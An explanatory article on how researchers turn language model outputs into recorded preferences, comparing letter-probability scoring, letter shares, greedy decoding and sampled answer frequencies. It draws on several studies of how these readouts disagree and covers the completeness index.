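# Token probabilities and sampled answers as measures of language model preferences

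## How is a preference read off a language model?

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and calculates how likely each possible next piece is. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Researchers now question these models much as they would question survey respondents or subjects in an economics experiment. They describe two or more options, ask the model to pick one, and record the pick as the model's preference. The options may be answers to an opinion poll, courses of action in a moral dilemma, investments, or outcomes in which the model gains power or avoids shutdown.

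When a human subject ticks a box, the researcher records the tick as the preference. With a language model, the researcher has to choose what to record. It could be the probabilities the model computes before it writes anything, the answer in one written reply, or a tally of the answers in a hundred replies to the same prompt. The procedure that turns a model's output into a recorded preference is called a *readout*. Two readouts can give opposite preferences for the same model and question.

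### From scores to text

A model reads and writes in *tokens*, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it computes a raw score, the *logit*, for every token in that vocabulary. A function named *softmax* then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p(i) = \frac{\exp(u_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/T)}$$

Here $u_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the *temperature*, which the experimenter sets. Only the gaps between logits matter, since adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps and favours the leading token, while one above 1 narrows them and spreads the probability more evenly. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that economists already know this formula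 from the random utility model, in which each option has a fixed value plus a random shock and the option with the highest total is chosen.

To produce text, the system picks a token, appends it, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. *Sampling* draws the token at random according to the probabilities. *Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable token, so in principle it gives the same reply every time. Users normally request it by setting the temperature to 0, because it is the limit of the formula as $T$ approaches 0. Because greedy decoding picks one token at a time, its reply may not be the most probable reply as a whole, and may not reach the same conclusion as most sampled replies.

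Many systems also exclude improbable tokens before they sample. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced the usual method, *top-p* or nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold $p$, rescales their probabilities to sum to one, and draws from that set. The method addressed two problems with text from GPT-2 Large, an early model. Decoding for the highest probability made the text repetitive, while sampling from the full distribution made it incoherent, because the probabilities of tens of thousands of unlikely tokens add up. Top-p sampling works well for writing stories, but it distorts measurements of how often a model picks an option, because it removes rare answers and inflates the rest. Buchanan and Foster therefore set $p$ to 1, which keeps every token.

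### Scoring the option letters

A *forced-choice* prompt asks the model to pick exactly one of the listed options. A typical prompt from Buchanan and Foster offers portfolio A, with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and portfolio B, with 12% and 20%. It tells the model to reply with only A or B and ends with "I choose Option". The next token should be a letter, so the researcher can read the answer from the probabilities at that position without generating any text. *First-token scoring* treats the option letter with the highest probability at the first position of the reply as the model's answer.

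Comparing the probabilities of answer tokens is a method borrowed from tests of knowledge. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) collected 15,908 exam questions in 57 subjects, a benchmark soon known as MMLU. They ended every prompt with "Answer:", compared the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D, and counted the most probable as the model's prediction. This was a natural choice at the time because the main model they tested, GPT-3, was a *base model*, which OpenAI had trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Given a question, such a model may well continue with another question. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Look at the Text* that free completions from base models were hard to interpret, whereas ranking the options always yields an answer. Older models such as BERT did not have this problem because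 researchers fitted them with a final layer that could output only the available options.

*Cloze* scoring is an older alternative to letter scoring. The prompt contains only the question, and the researcher computes how probable each full answer text is as its continuation. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, trace likelihood-based multiple choice to an appendix of the GPT-3 paper and describe much of the later practice as folk knowledge. Robinson and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, argued for listing lettered options in the prompt, but still called cloze prompting universal practice. They also found that models differ greatly in their ability to tie a symbol to the option it stands for, which letter scoring requires.

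A model's score can depend heavily on whether it is tested with cloze scoring or answer letters. Biderman and colleagues tested GPT-NeoX-20B, a base model, on an easy set of school science questions, and it scored 72.4% with cloze scoring but 26.5% with letters, which is about chance. Mistral-7B did better with letters on a harder set, scoring 72.4% compared with 50.1% with cloze scoring. A model that chooses between two lettered options at chance may therefore be unable to use the letters rather than indifferent between the options.

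Researchers still score base models by likelihood. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) find that cloze is the better format for models of 2 billion parameters and that letters become competitive at larger sizes. Cloze is awkward for questions about preference, though, because the model never sees the alternatives, and its score for an option partly reflects how common that wording is in general. One correction that Qian and colleagues test subtracts the log-probability the model gives the answer text without the question.

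*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) defines two numbers that letter scoring can yield. The raw probability of a letter is its probability among all tokens. The *letter share* is that probability divided by the total probability of all the option letters at that position. It therefore excludes the *off-menu probability*, the chance that the next token is none of the listed letters. A report that gives only letter shares hides how much this probability varies by model. When Buchanan and Foster started each model's reply with "I choose Option", Llama 3.1 70B still placed about a quarter of its probability off-menu, while Qwen 3 and Gemma 4 placed less than 0.1% there.

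Researchers also have to decide how to handle duplicate and missing answer tokens. The same answer can exist as several tokens, such as "A", "a" and a variant with a leading space, and *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports many cases in which pooling them changed the top answer. (The paper describes this as summing logits, but its own example sums probabilities, which is the operation that makes sense.) Commercial interfaces often return only the 20 most probable tokens, so an answer letter can be missing. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026), which puts survey questions to models, fills such gaps by dividing the probability not covered by the 20 tokens among the missing letters. It caps each missing letter at the probability of the least probable letter observed, then rescales. The resulting distribution looks complete, but its values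 for the missing letters are guesses.

### Why researchers began to read the text

Instruction tuning removed the original reason for letter scoring, because a tuned model can answer the question in words. Its response often opens with something other than a letter. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, give the examples of a conversational "Sure" and a refusal to discuss a sensitive topic. They also report one model whose most probable letter disagreed with its text on more than 60% of opinion questions. The alternative measure is the *written answer*, which is the option or refusal that a reader or classifier finds in the full text.

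The option a model chose can be hard to extract from a written reply. In the same study, simple string matching identified it correctly in 55% of replies, while a classifier that the researchers trained on 1,000 hand-labelled replies did so in 99%. Rules can also fail without anyone noticing. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* describes a parser that accepts the first character of a reply whenever that character is a valid option letter. On a question with options A to J, this parser would record a reply beginning "I would pick B" as a choice of option I.

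Letter scoring still has defenders. It needs only one pass through the model, whereas a written reply needs one pass per token. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* argues that for a reasonably competent model, the relative letter probabilities stay meaningful even if the reply would have opened with filler such as "The answer is". This assumes that replies opening with filler go on to choose the options in the same proportions as replies opening with a letter, which is an empirical claim and can be false.

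Limited access, like tuning, pushed researchers toward sampled answers. Anyone can download an open-weight model and read its logits, but for a closed model researchers get only what the company's interface returns. Biderman and colleagues note that many interfaces withhold log-probabilities, which forces evaluators to use generated text. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning, could obtain the top 20 log-probabilities for GPT-4o but none for Claude 3.5, Gemini Flash 2.0 or the reasoning models it tested. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, so their first token would reveal little about the choice anyway. In the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* on OpenAI's developer forum, users quote the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", though one still got some values from GPT-5.1. An error quoted in another thread, *Temperature in GPT-5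 models*, rejects the temperature setting too. If that is the case, nobody can request greedy decoding from those models either.

A single results table may therefore mix readouts. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) ranks answers by likelihood for open-weight models and reads generated text for closed ones. Buchanan and Foster also read logits directly from seven open-weight models, but for most of the closed ones they send each prompt many times and count the answers. This gives the *answer frequency*, the share of repeated samples of one prompt in which the written answer is a given option.

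### A worked example

Suppose a forced-choice prompt offers options A and B, and the model gives "A" a probability of 0.40, "B" 0.10 and "I" 0.50 as the first token of its reply. Replies that open with "A" or "B" choose that option. Replies that open with "I" choose B 80% of the time ("I would go with B") and refuse 20% of the time ("I don't have preferences"). Suppose also that taking the most probable token at each step after "I" produces a reply that chooses B.

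The letter share of A is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10), or 80%. The answer frequency of B is the share of replies that open with "B" plus the share that open with "I" and then choose B, which is 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.50, or 50%.

| Readout | Result |
|---|---|
| First-token scoring | A |
| Letter share | A 80%, B 20% |
| Answer frequency (temperature 1, no truncation) | B 50%, A 40%, refusal 10% |
| Greedy decoding | B every time |
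| One sampled reply | A with probability 0.40, B 0.50, refusal 0.10 |

The table's arithmetic is correct, but different measures of the same model can lead to opposite conclusions. The 80% letter share suggests a clear preference for A, but it describes only the half of the replies that open with a letter, and in this model those replies differ from the other half. A hundred runs of greedy decoding would produce B every time, which would look like a unanimous preference, but the runs would agree because greedy decoding always picks the most probable token.

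The measured preference also depends on the researcher's settings. Discarding refusals raises B's frequency from 50% to 56%. At temperature 0.5, the first-position probabilities become 0.38 for "A", 0.02 for "B" and 0.60 for "I", and the letter share of A rises to 94% although the model has not changed. Top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9 keeps "I" and "A" as first tokens, since together they just reach the threshold, and excludes "B". If the responses that begin with "I" still split the same way, answers A and B then tie at 44% each.

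Sampled replies show what a model would write and how often it would write each answer, for one prompt and one set of decoding settings. More samples make the frequencies more precise, but neither the answers nor their frequencies necessarily reflect a preference. When Buchanan and Foster offered models the same portfolio under both answer letters, so that there was nothing to prefer, Gemma 4 31B and Claude 4.6 Sonnet still put practically all their probability on one of the two letters.

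## Do the letter probabilities agree with the answers models write?

For several popular chat models from early 2024, the letter probabilities often disagreed with the written answers. In the worst case, the most probable letter differed from the written answer on about two-thirds of opinion questions. The two agreed more often in larger models, even at that time. Results for models from 2025 depend a good deal on which kind of agreement the researchers measured.

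Letter probabilities and written answers can agree on the top option for each question, on the distribution of answers, or on the ranking of models, and one kind of agreement does not guarantee another. Suppose a model's letter probabilities favor A on one question and B on the next, but it writes B and then A. The model chooses A half the time by either measure, yet the two measures disagree on both questions.

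Researchers measure disagreement with the *mismatch rate*, the share of questions on which the most probable letter differs from the written answer. This rate means little unless it is compared with chance, because the letter and the answer would sometimes match even if they were unrelated. Unrelated choices would differ on 80% of questions with five equally popular options, but on only 50% of questions with two. Mismatch rates from survey questions with many options therefore do not apply directly to choices between two outcomes.

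### The top option

In *My Answer is C*, Wang and colleagues tested six chat models, three from Meta's Llama 2 family and three from Mistral AI, on 414 questions about public issues from OpinionQA, a collection of Pew Research Center survey questions. They asked each question ten times with the options in a different order, because models tend to favour particular letters or positions. They then compared the most probable option letter for the reply's first token with the choice that a classifier they had trained found in the full reply, generated with greedy decoding. "Refused" was one of the listed options, and they counted a refusal in the model's own words as choosing it.

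They also varied the instruction. In the mildest version, they told the model to select one of the listed options. In the second, they also told it to give only a single letter, and in the third, to start its answer with a single letter. In the last, they kept the mild wording but added a template, a dummy question with options named "Option 1" to "Option 3" and the line "Answer: C".

In the Llama 2 family, the mismatch rate fell from 66.2% for the model with 7 billion parameters to 13.3% for the one with 70 billion. The Mistral models generally had lower rates. Stricter wording reduced the mismatch in five of the six models but did not remove it. A higher temperature also lowered both mismatch and refusals, but made answers less consistent.

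Refusals account for part of the disagreement. Llama 2 7B refused 51.4% of the time, and Llama 2 70B less than 10%. The paper plots the share of mismatches due to refusal but doesn't print the numbers. If the 66.2% mismatch rate and the 51.4% refusal rate belong to the same wording, then at least about 15 percentage points of mismatch came from replies that did pick an option, or about three in ten of those replies. So even with refusals removed, the letter probabilities would often have disagreed with this model's written answers.

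The template increased the disagreement between letter probabilities and written answers in five of the six models. With "Answer: C" in the prompt, letter scoring recorded C as the choice of Llama 2 70B about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under the strictest wording. The researchers kept moving the options between letters, so a stable opinion could not produce that pattern. The written answers were spread more evenly, but when the researchers changed the line to "Answer: A/B/C", both the written answers and the letter probabilities shifted towards A and B. Example answers are common in tests of knowledge, but Wang and colleagues advise against them for opinion questions, which have no correct answer to put in the example.

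Opinion questions also have no correct answers, so they can't show whether letter probabilities or written answers are the better measure. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison in a follow-up, *Look at the Text*, using questions from MMLU, the exam benchmark for which letter scoring first became popular. They added Google's Gemma 7B to the models tested, and all the prompts asked for a single letter.

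| Model | Mismatch rate | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first-token scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 50.8% | 30.2% |

Written answers scored higher for every model, and the advantage was largest for Gemma, which also had the highest mismatch rate. This is decent evidence that letter scoring underestimated what these models knew. It is only indirect evidence about preferences, because preferences have no answer key.

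The table also shows that similar overall scores can hide disagreement on individual questions. The two readouts gave different answers for Mistral 7B v0.2 on about one question in ten, but its accuracy hardly changed because the differing answers were correct about as often under either readout.

One MMLU subject, moral scenarios, is closer to research on preferences. Llama 2 7B refused all 895 of its questions. First-token scoring still assigns an answer to each, so a researcher who didn't read the text would record 895 moral judgements that the model never wrote.

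Agreement on the top option was good where the model reliably began its answer with a letter, as the Mistral models usually did. *MORABLES*, which asks models to match a fable to one of five morals, reports equivalent results from the probabilities of the option letters and from the first token the model generates. This is nearly guaranteed because *MORABLES* set the temperature to 0 where possible, and at that setting the two can differ only when the first token is not an option letter. The result indicates that models seldom began with anything else under its prompt, but it does not compare letter probabilities with full replies.

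### Stability under rewording

A readout that changes its answer when someone misspells a word in the question is a poor measure of preference, whatever it agrees with. In the follow-up, Wang and colleagues introduced typos into MMLU questions, swapped letters and words, reordered the options, and added three new ones: "No correct answer", "Refuse" and "I don't know". For most of these changes they measured consistency by the entropy of the answers over repeated runs:

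$$H = -\sum_i P_i \log_2 P_i$$

Here $P_i$ is the share of runs that gave answer $i$. The entropy is 0 if the answer never changes and 2 if four answers are equally common.

Reordering the options reduced consistency the most. The entropy for Llama 2 7B was 1.04 with first-token scoring and 0.68 with written answers, and for Gemma it was 0.87 and 0.56. For Mistral 7B v0.2, whose first-token and written answers mostly agreed, it was 0.52 with both methods. Adding the three extra options changed up to nearly 70% of first-token answers in the Llama and Gemma models. In Mistral it changed about a quarter of answers with either method.

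Correcting the letter probabilities helped only partly. The researchers used PriDe, which estimates and removes a model's bias towards each letter. In the two models with mismatch rates above 50%, written answers still had less position bias than the corrected letter probabilities. Reading the probabilities at a later token, to skip the opening that Llama and Gemma models usually write, helped slightly.

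However, some of the stability of written answers comes from refusals, because a model that refuses every time has an entropy of 0. On the opinion questions with the mildest instruction, Wang and colleagues found an entropy of 1.19 for Llama 2 7B's letters and only 0.41 for its text, but the model refused about half the time. Its written answers to the moral scenarios showed no position bias because it never chose a position. Mixtral was an exception, with letters that were more stable than its text (entropies of 0.52 and 0.68).

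These models are now old, but *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) tested newer open-weight models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The prompts described a person and asked the model to predict that person's vote or opinion. The study compared eight ways of obtaining the model's answer across 32 million simulated responses, using surveys of American and German voters. Each question appeared with lettered options or full answer texts, in the original or reversed order.

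The table gives the agreement between these four versions of a question. The measure is Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Readout | 1–3B parameters | 7–8B | 32–70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| The same, with only answer tokens permitted | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| Token probabilities after "My answer is" | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
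| Written choice in a fixed format | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Written reasoning, then a choice | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Stated distribution | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Free text, then classification | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Free text, then a stated distribution | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.69 |

A *stated distribution* is the set of percentages a model writes when asked how likely each option is. In the largest models, written choices were far more stable than first-token probabilities, so the 2024 finding extends beyond Llama 2 and Gemma. The smallest models were unstable under every readout, so switching from letters to text would not have helped much.

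In the table, the written choice in a fixed format reached 0.74, compared with 0.53 for first-token probabilities. Both methods limit the model to valid options in similar ways, and under greedy decoding the written choice is the most probable permitted continuation. Since both use the same underlying probabilities, the difference probably comes from the format and the surrounding text rather than from sampling.

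Ahnert and colleagues also compared the predictions with the human respondents' answers. They used the F1 score, which averages performance over the answer options and is 1 for perfect prediction. Having models write their choice in a fixed format, rather than using first-token probabilities, raised F1 by 0.15 for the 2016 American election and by 0.24 and 0.22 for the German elections of 2017 and 2025. On seven questions about social change in America, the gain was a negligible 0.015. Invalid responses counted as errors, which hurt the token-based methods, especially in small models and reasoning models. In larger models, scores from token probabilities could come close to those from the other methods.

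The researchers recommend against using token probabilities to simulate surveys, and their results support that advice. The results do not show which readout best captures a model's own preferences, because the task was to predict someone else's. The study also measured how close each readout came to human answers, not how often two readouts agreed. The paper leaves open whether its findings extend to tests of a model's alignment.

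### The distribution of answers

*Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) measured beliefs, not preferences, but it obtained letter probabilities and written answers from the same prompts, so the two can be compared unusually directly. The paper studied a side effect of training models on synthetic documents about invented companies and products. After such training, a model may start to treat other invented things as real. The researchers compared a model trained directly on the documents with a "grafted" one. To make the grafted model, they trained an earlier version, from before it had learned to act as an assistant, and added the resulting change in weights to the finished assistant.

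In a typical prompt, the researchers asked whether "Tavoxidine", a made-up name, was real or fictional, and started the model's reply with "It is". The probability readout compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next words, adjusted for length. For the sampling readout, the researchers drew eight continuations of each prompt at temperature 0.8 and had another model judge whether each one asserted that the thing existed. They did this for 125 people, places, companies, AI systems and objects.

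The relative probabilities of the two answer words correlated strongly with the answers the models wrote (0.974), even though the two words were often improbable. Their median combined probability was below 5% in four of the seven question wordings for Qwen3-14B and five of the seven for Llama 3.3 70B.

The correlation is over 72 group averages, however, such as the average belief of one version of Llama in famous fictional characters. It gives no mismatch rate for single questions. A correlation also ignores any uniform stretching of the scale, and sampling did tend to push beliefs towards the extremes. These are the averages for Llama 3.3 70B after the first stage of training:

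| Average belief that the thing is real | Probabilities | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Famous fiction, model trained directly | 44.8% | 17.6% |
| Famous fiction, grafted model | 13.7% | 2.0% |
| Made-up names, model trained directly | 71.3% | 65.0% |
| Made-up names, grafted model | 27.5% | 5.2% |

Both readouts favour grafting, but they differ on how much it helps, and neither consistently gives the larger estimate. For famous fiction, the gap between the two models falls from 31 points with letter probabilities to 16 with sampled answers. (On Nutter and colleagues' main measure, which also accounts for belief in real things, it falls from 33.8 to 15.8.) For made-up names, it rises from 44 points to 60. Either readout therefore shows which training method did less damage, but the estimated size of the damage depends on which one is used.

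The sampling figures also depend on how unclear replies are treated. For made-up names, the judge reached a clear verdict on only 32% of replies from the directly trained Llama, compared with 71% from the grafted one. The 60-point gap comes from discarding the unclear replies. It drops to 44 points if they count as denials that the thing exists, and to 25 if each counts as half a yes. Here, the treatment of unclear replies mattered more than the choice between probabilities and samples.

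Research on value judgements has found less agreement, but the comparison was less controlled. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) presented models with situations in which a government restricts a right, for example by detaining people without charge after threats to infrastructure. GPT-4.1 generated 144 scenarios in English, which the researchers translated into seven other languages. In one condition, the model under test rated its endorsement from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse). In the other, it wrote a paragraph, which GPT-4.1 placed on the same scale. Shen and colleagues (2025) had already compared token logits, whole-sequence probabilities and open-ended text as measures of values, and found all three sensitive to changes in the prompt.

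For six models, the ratings came from the probabilities of the digits 1 to 5, rescaled to add up to one, just as letter shares are calculated from the probabilities of letters. The other models did not return log-probabilities, so the researchers sampled the rating ten times at temperature 1. They sampled five paragraphs per scenario from every model at temperature 0.6.

Agreement varied by model. Samway and colleagues compared the two distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when distributions are identical. In both conditions and all the languages, the distributions were similar for Qwen 2.5 72B and Qwen 3 235B but dissimilar for Llama 3.3 70B. For Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 2, the disagreement was greatest in English, so unfamiliarity with the language cannot be the general explanation.

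Some of this divergence may come from errors in scoring the paragraphs. When two people rated 100 paragraphs, they gave the same score 56% of the time and were within one point of each other 95% of the time. GPT-4.1's scores exactly matched one rater's on 80% of the paragraphs and the other's on 62%. One-point errors on a five-point scale are enough to make two similar distributions look different.

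### The ranking of models

Many studies report which model is the most accurate, the most cautious or the most willing to break a rule, and such a ranking can be right even if every score is off. On MMLU, first-token scoring and written answers put the first six models in the table of mismatch rates in the same order. Gemma, however, ranks last by first-token scoring but ahead of both smaller Llama 2 models by written answers. A ranking seems reliable when the readouts are wrong by similar amounts for every model, but Gemma often opened with something other than a letter, which lowered its first-token score by twenty points.

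In the human-rights study the ranking fell apart. Samway and colleagues asked four graduate students to rate 20 of the English scenarios and reported how far each model's average was from theirs, which was 2.86. Adding those differences back gives the models' own averages:

| Model | Source of the 1–5 rating | Rating | Score of paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Medium 3 | samples | 3.25 | 3.14 |
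| GPT-4o | probabilities | 3.20 | 3.04 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | probabilities | 3.20 | 3.40 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | probabilities | 3.20 | 3.16 |
| Qwen 3 235B | samples | 3.15 | 3.33 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | probabilities | 3.10 | 3.71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | probabilities | 3.00 | 3.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | samples | 3.00 | 2.26 |
| Mistral Large 2 | samples | 3.00 | 3.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | samples | 2.95 | 2.63 |
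| DeepSeek V3 | probabilities | 2.90 | 3.33 |

The last two columns have almost no rank correlation (about 0.01). For example, Claude Sonnet 4 and Mistral Large 2 tie at 3.00 when they answer with a number, but when they answer in paragraphs, Claude endorses the restrictions least of the eleven models and Mistral Large 2 endorses them second most.

Twenty scenarios are too few to establish a ranking, and the numerical ratings span only 0.35 points, so small errors could reorder them. The ratings are all multiples of 0.05, as averages of twenty whole numbers would be, so this comparison appears to use a single rating per scenario, not the full distribution of probabilities. But the paragraph scores span 1.45 points, which is hard to attribute to chance alone. The numerical ratings seem to have missed real differences in what the models write.

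The paper also reports that no model differed significantly from the human raters in its numerical answers, while nine of the eleven did in their paragraphs. Part of this contrast between formats comes from statistical precision, because the researchers had five paragraphs per scenario and could detect smaller differences in them. Mistral Medium 3, for example, was further from the humans in its ratings (0.39 points) than in its paragraphs (0.28), but only the difference in its paragraphs was significant.

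In the study, asking for a number instead of a paragraph was apparently enough to change a model's answer, even when no token probabilities were used. For the models without log-probabilities, the ratings and the paragraphs were both sampled, yet they differed by 0.37 points on average, compared with 0.27 for the models whose ratings came from probabilities. Claude, whose ratings were also sampled, had the largest gap, at 0.74. The study's results therefore may not be evidence that probabilities and text disagree.

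The newest models in these direct comparisons date from 2025. For closed models that return no log-probabilities, researchers can still compare short answers with long ones.

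## Why do letter probabilities and written answers come apart?

Letter probabilities describe the first token of a reply, while the written answer depends on the whole reply. The two can differ when the model starts with something other than a letter, or starts with a letter and then writes something that changes the answer. Researchers can also cause a difference by miscounting the tokens that stand for a letter.

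### Replies that start with something else

Suppose for now that a reply that opens with a letter always chooses that option. The answer frequency of option A is then

$$F_A = C\,s_A + (1-C)\,q_A$$

where $C$ is the probability that the first token is one of the listed letters, $s_A$ is the letter share of A, and $q_A$ is the share of the remaining replies that go on to choose A. Subtracting the letter share from both sides gives the gap between the two readouts:

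$$F_A - s_A = (1-C)(q_A - s_A)$$

The gap between A's letter share and its answer frequency is the off-menu probability multiplied by the difference in how often the two groups of replies give A. If replies that open with "Sure" give A as often as replies that open with a letter, the gap is zero, however rarely the model opens with a letter. This may be why Nutter and colleagues found close agreement even where their two answer words together had less than 5% of the probability. In the earlier worked example, half the replies opened with "I" and none of those gave A, so A's answer frequency was only 40%, although its letter share was 80%.

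A reader who sees only the letter share can't tell these cases apart, because dividing by the total removes $C$. Probabilities of 0.40 and 0.10 give A a share of 80%, and so do probabilities of 0.004 and 0.001.

A refusal chooses none of the options, so it lowers the answer frequency $q$ for some options without raising it for others. The letter shares still add up to 100%. If a model opens with a letter in one reply out of ten and refuses in the other nine, a letter share of 80% for A corresponds to an answer frequency of 8%. Buchanan and Foster drop sampled replies that they can't read as A or B before estimating a model's attitude to risk, and report the dropped share separately. This is reasonable for questions about portfolios, where a missing letter probably reflects formatting, but when a model refuses to answer a question about shutdown, the refusal may be its most informative reply.

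Researchers can list refusal as one of the options, as Wang and colleagues did with "Refused", so that the letters can record it. But a third option can also change the odds between the first two. Buchanan and Foster tested this by adding a portfolio C with a lower return and a higher risk than both A and B, which should have made no difference. They scored the result as

$$I = \frac{2}{1+\exp(|D|)}$$

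where $D$ is the change in the log odds of A against B, so that a score of 1 means no change. Average scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. A single comparison would score 0.122 if the odds changed by a factor of 15, and 0.920 if they changed by 17%. A refusal option is not a bad portfolio, but a model whose odds move that much for an option it should ignore could easily react to one it might choose.

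### Several tokens for one letter

One letter can exist as several tokens, so Buchanan and Foster add up the probabilities of all tokens that match the letter, ignoring spaces and case. Llama 3.1's vocabulary has seven such tokens for A and eight for B.

Leaving out some of the tokens that represent a letter can reverse the answer. Suppose a model gives "A" a probability of 0.25, "A" with a leading space 0.20, and "B" 0.35. Without the leading-space variant, B looks like the preferred answer, but A has 0.45 in total. The omitted 0.20 would also count as an invalid answer, so the model would seem worse at following the format than it is.

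Adding up the probabilities of too many tokens causes a different error. The lower-case "a" with a leading space is also the indefinite article, and a capital "A" can begin a reply such as "A difficult choice, but I prefer B". The error favours A because "B" is not a word. The article is unlikely straight after "I choose Option", where Buchanan and Foster read their probabilities, but more likely at the start of an unprompted reply.

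Buchanan and Foster also note that models trained to write markdown, a simple formatting code, may put an asterisk before the letter to make it bold. Combining tokens can't fix this, because the asterisk is the same whichever letter follows, so the researcher has to read the next position as well. Suppose a reply opens with "A" with probability 0.3, "B" with 0.1, and asterisks with 0.6, and the letter after the asterisks is A 30% of the time and B 70%. The letter share of A at the first position is 75%. When the bold letters are included, A has a total probability of 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.48 and B has 0.52.

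### The completeness index

Buchanan and Foster call the total probability of the listed letters the *completeness index*:

$$C = \sum_{i \in M} p(i)$$

Here $M$ is the set of letter tokens on the menu, so the index is one minus the off-menu probability. Its name comes from an axiom in economics that requires a chooser to be able to rank any two options. The index measures only how likely the next token is to be one of the letters.

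On their portfolio questions, the average index was above 0.999 for Qwen 3 (8B and 14B), Gemma 4 31B and Ministral 3 8B. It was 0.996 for Gemma 2 9B, 0.902 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.758 for Llama 3.1 70B. They do not report which tokens received the rest of Llama's probability. For closed models, they used the share of sampled replies they could read as a valid letter, which was 0.964 for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, 0.970 for Claude 4.5 Haiku, 0.998 for GPT-4o, and 1.000 for GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, partly because they wrote the start of the reply for the open-weight models.

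The index also depends on temperature, which Buchanan and Foster fixed at 1. In the worked example, where "I" is the most probable first token, the index is 0.50 at temperature 1 and 0.40 at temperature 0.5. It is zero under greedy decoding, because every reply then opens with "I".

The formula for the gap implies that the letter share and the answer frequency differ by at most $1 - C$, as long as replies that open with a letter keep that letter as their final answer. The maximum difference is 0.1 percentage points at an index of 0.999 and 24 points at 0.758. At 0.758, a letter share of 60% for A is compatible with an answer frequency anywhere from 45% to 70%, and A would need a letter share above 66% to guarantee that it appears more often than B in the written answers.

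These limits apply to one prompt, and an average can hide a lot of variation. An average of 0.758 could mean a similar value on every question, or a value near 1 on three-quarters of the questions and near 0 on the rest. Dropping the questions with low values doesn't solve this, because they may be the ones the model is most likely to refuse or answer with conditions. In one robustness check, Buchanan and Foster filtered out unreadable answers and cases of low completeness, which left 661 of 680 pairs of questions for Llama 3.1 70B.

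Later text can change the answer even when the completeness index is near 1. A model can write "A has the better return, but I would choose B", which letter scoring records as A. The index counts this reply as fully on-menu, so researchers can find such cases only by generating the rest of the reply, which a one-token protocol does not do.

The letter a model picks may also have little to do with the option it labels. Gemma 4 31B has a completeness index of 1.000, but it almost always picked the same letter when two portfolios were identical. Llama 3.1 8B has the second-lowest index of the twelve models, but its odds were the most stable when Buchanan and Foster added the inferior portfolio. Completeness measures how well a model keeps to the format, and a model can do that without a stable preference.

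Low completeness can also distort comparisons between conditions. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 22 open-weight models choose famous wrong answers over obscure right ones, taking the most probable of the tokens A to D as the answer. The paper argues that differences between its conditions can't be measurement artefacts because every condition uses the same scoring, but this holds only if replies outside A to D are about as common, and differ from the other replies about as much, in each condition. It also reports a separate check of the scoring. In one condition the right answer was "None of the above", which a model might write out in words instead of giving its letter. Qwen2.5-7B scored 41.0% in the baseline condition but 3.2% in this one. Scoring could explain part of such a drop, but the drop is hardly a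 general pattern, since DeepSeek-V2-Lite rose from 31.2% to 68.6%.

### Interfaces that return only 20 tokens

Researchers need the probability of every letter token to calculate the index exactly, but a list of the 20 most probable tokens may leave some out. A missing token is no more probable than any of the 20 listed, so its probability is less than 1/21, or about 5%. Several missing variants of a letter could add up to more.

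Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) dealt with this limit in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, where Gemini 2.5 Flash rated answers about images from 1 to 5. They read the probabilities of the five digits after the word "Score:" at the end of the model's written analysis, and gave any missing digit a probability of 0.00001 (a natural logarithm of about −11.5). Fewer than 0.5% of the Gemini samples needed this substitution, and changing the logarithm to −9 or −15 had no measurable effect on the results.

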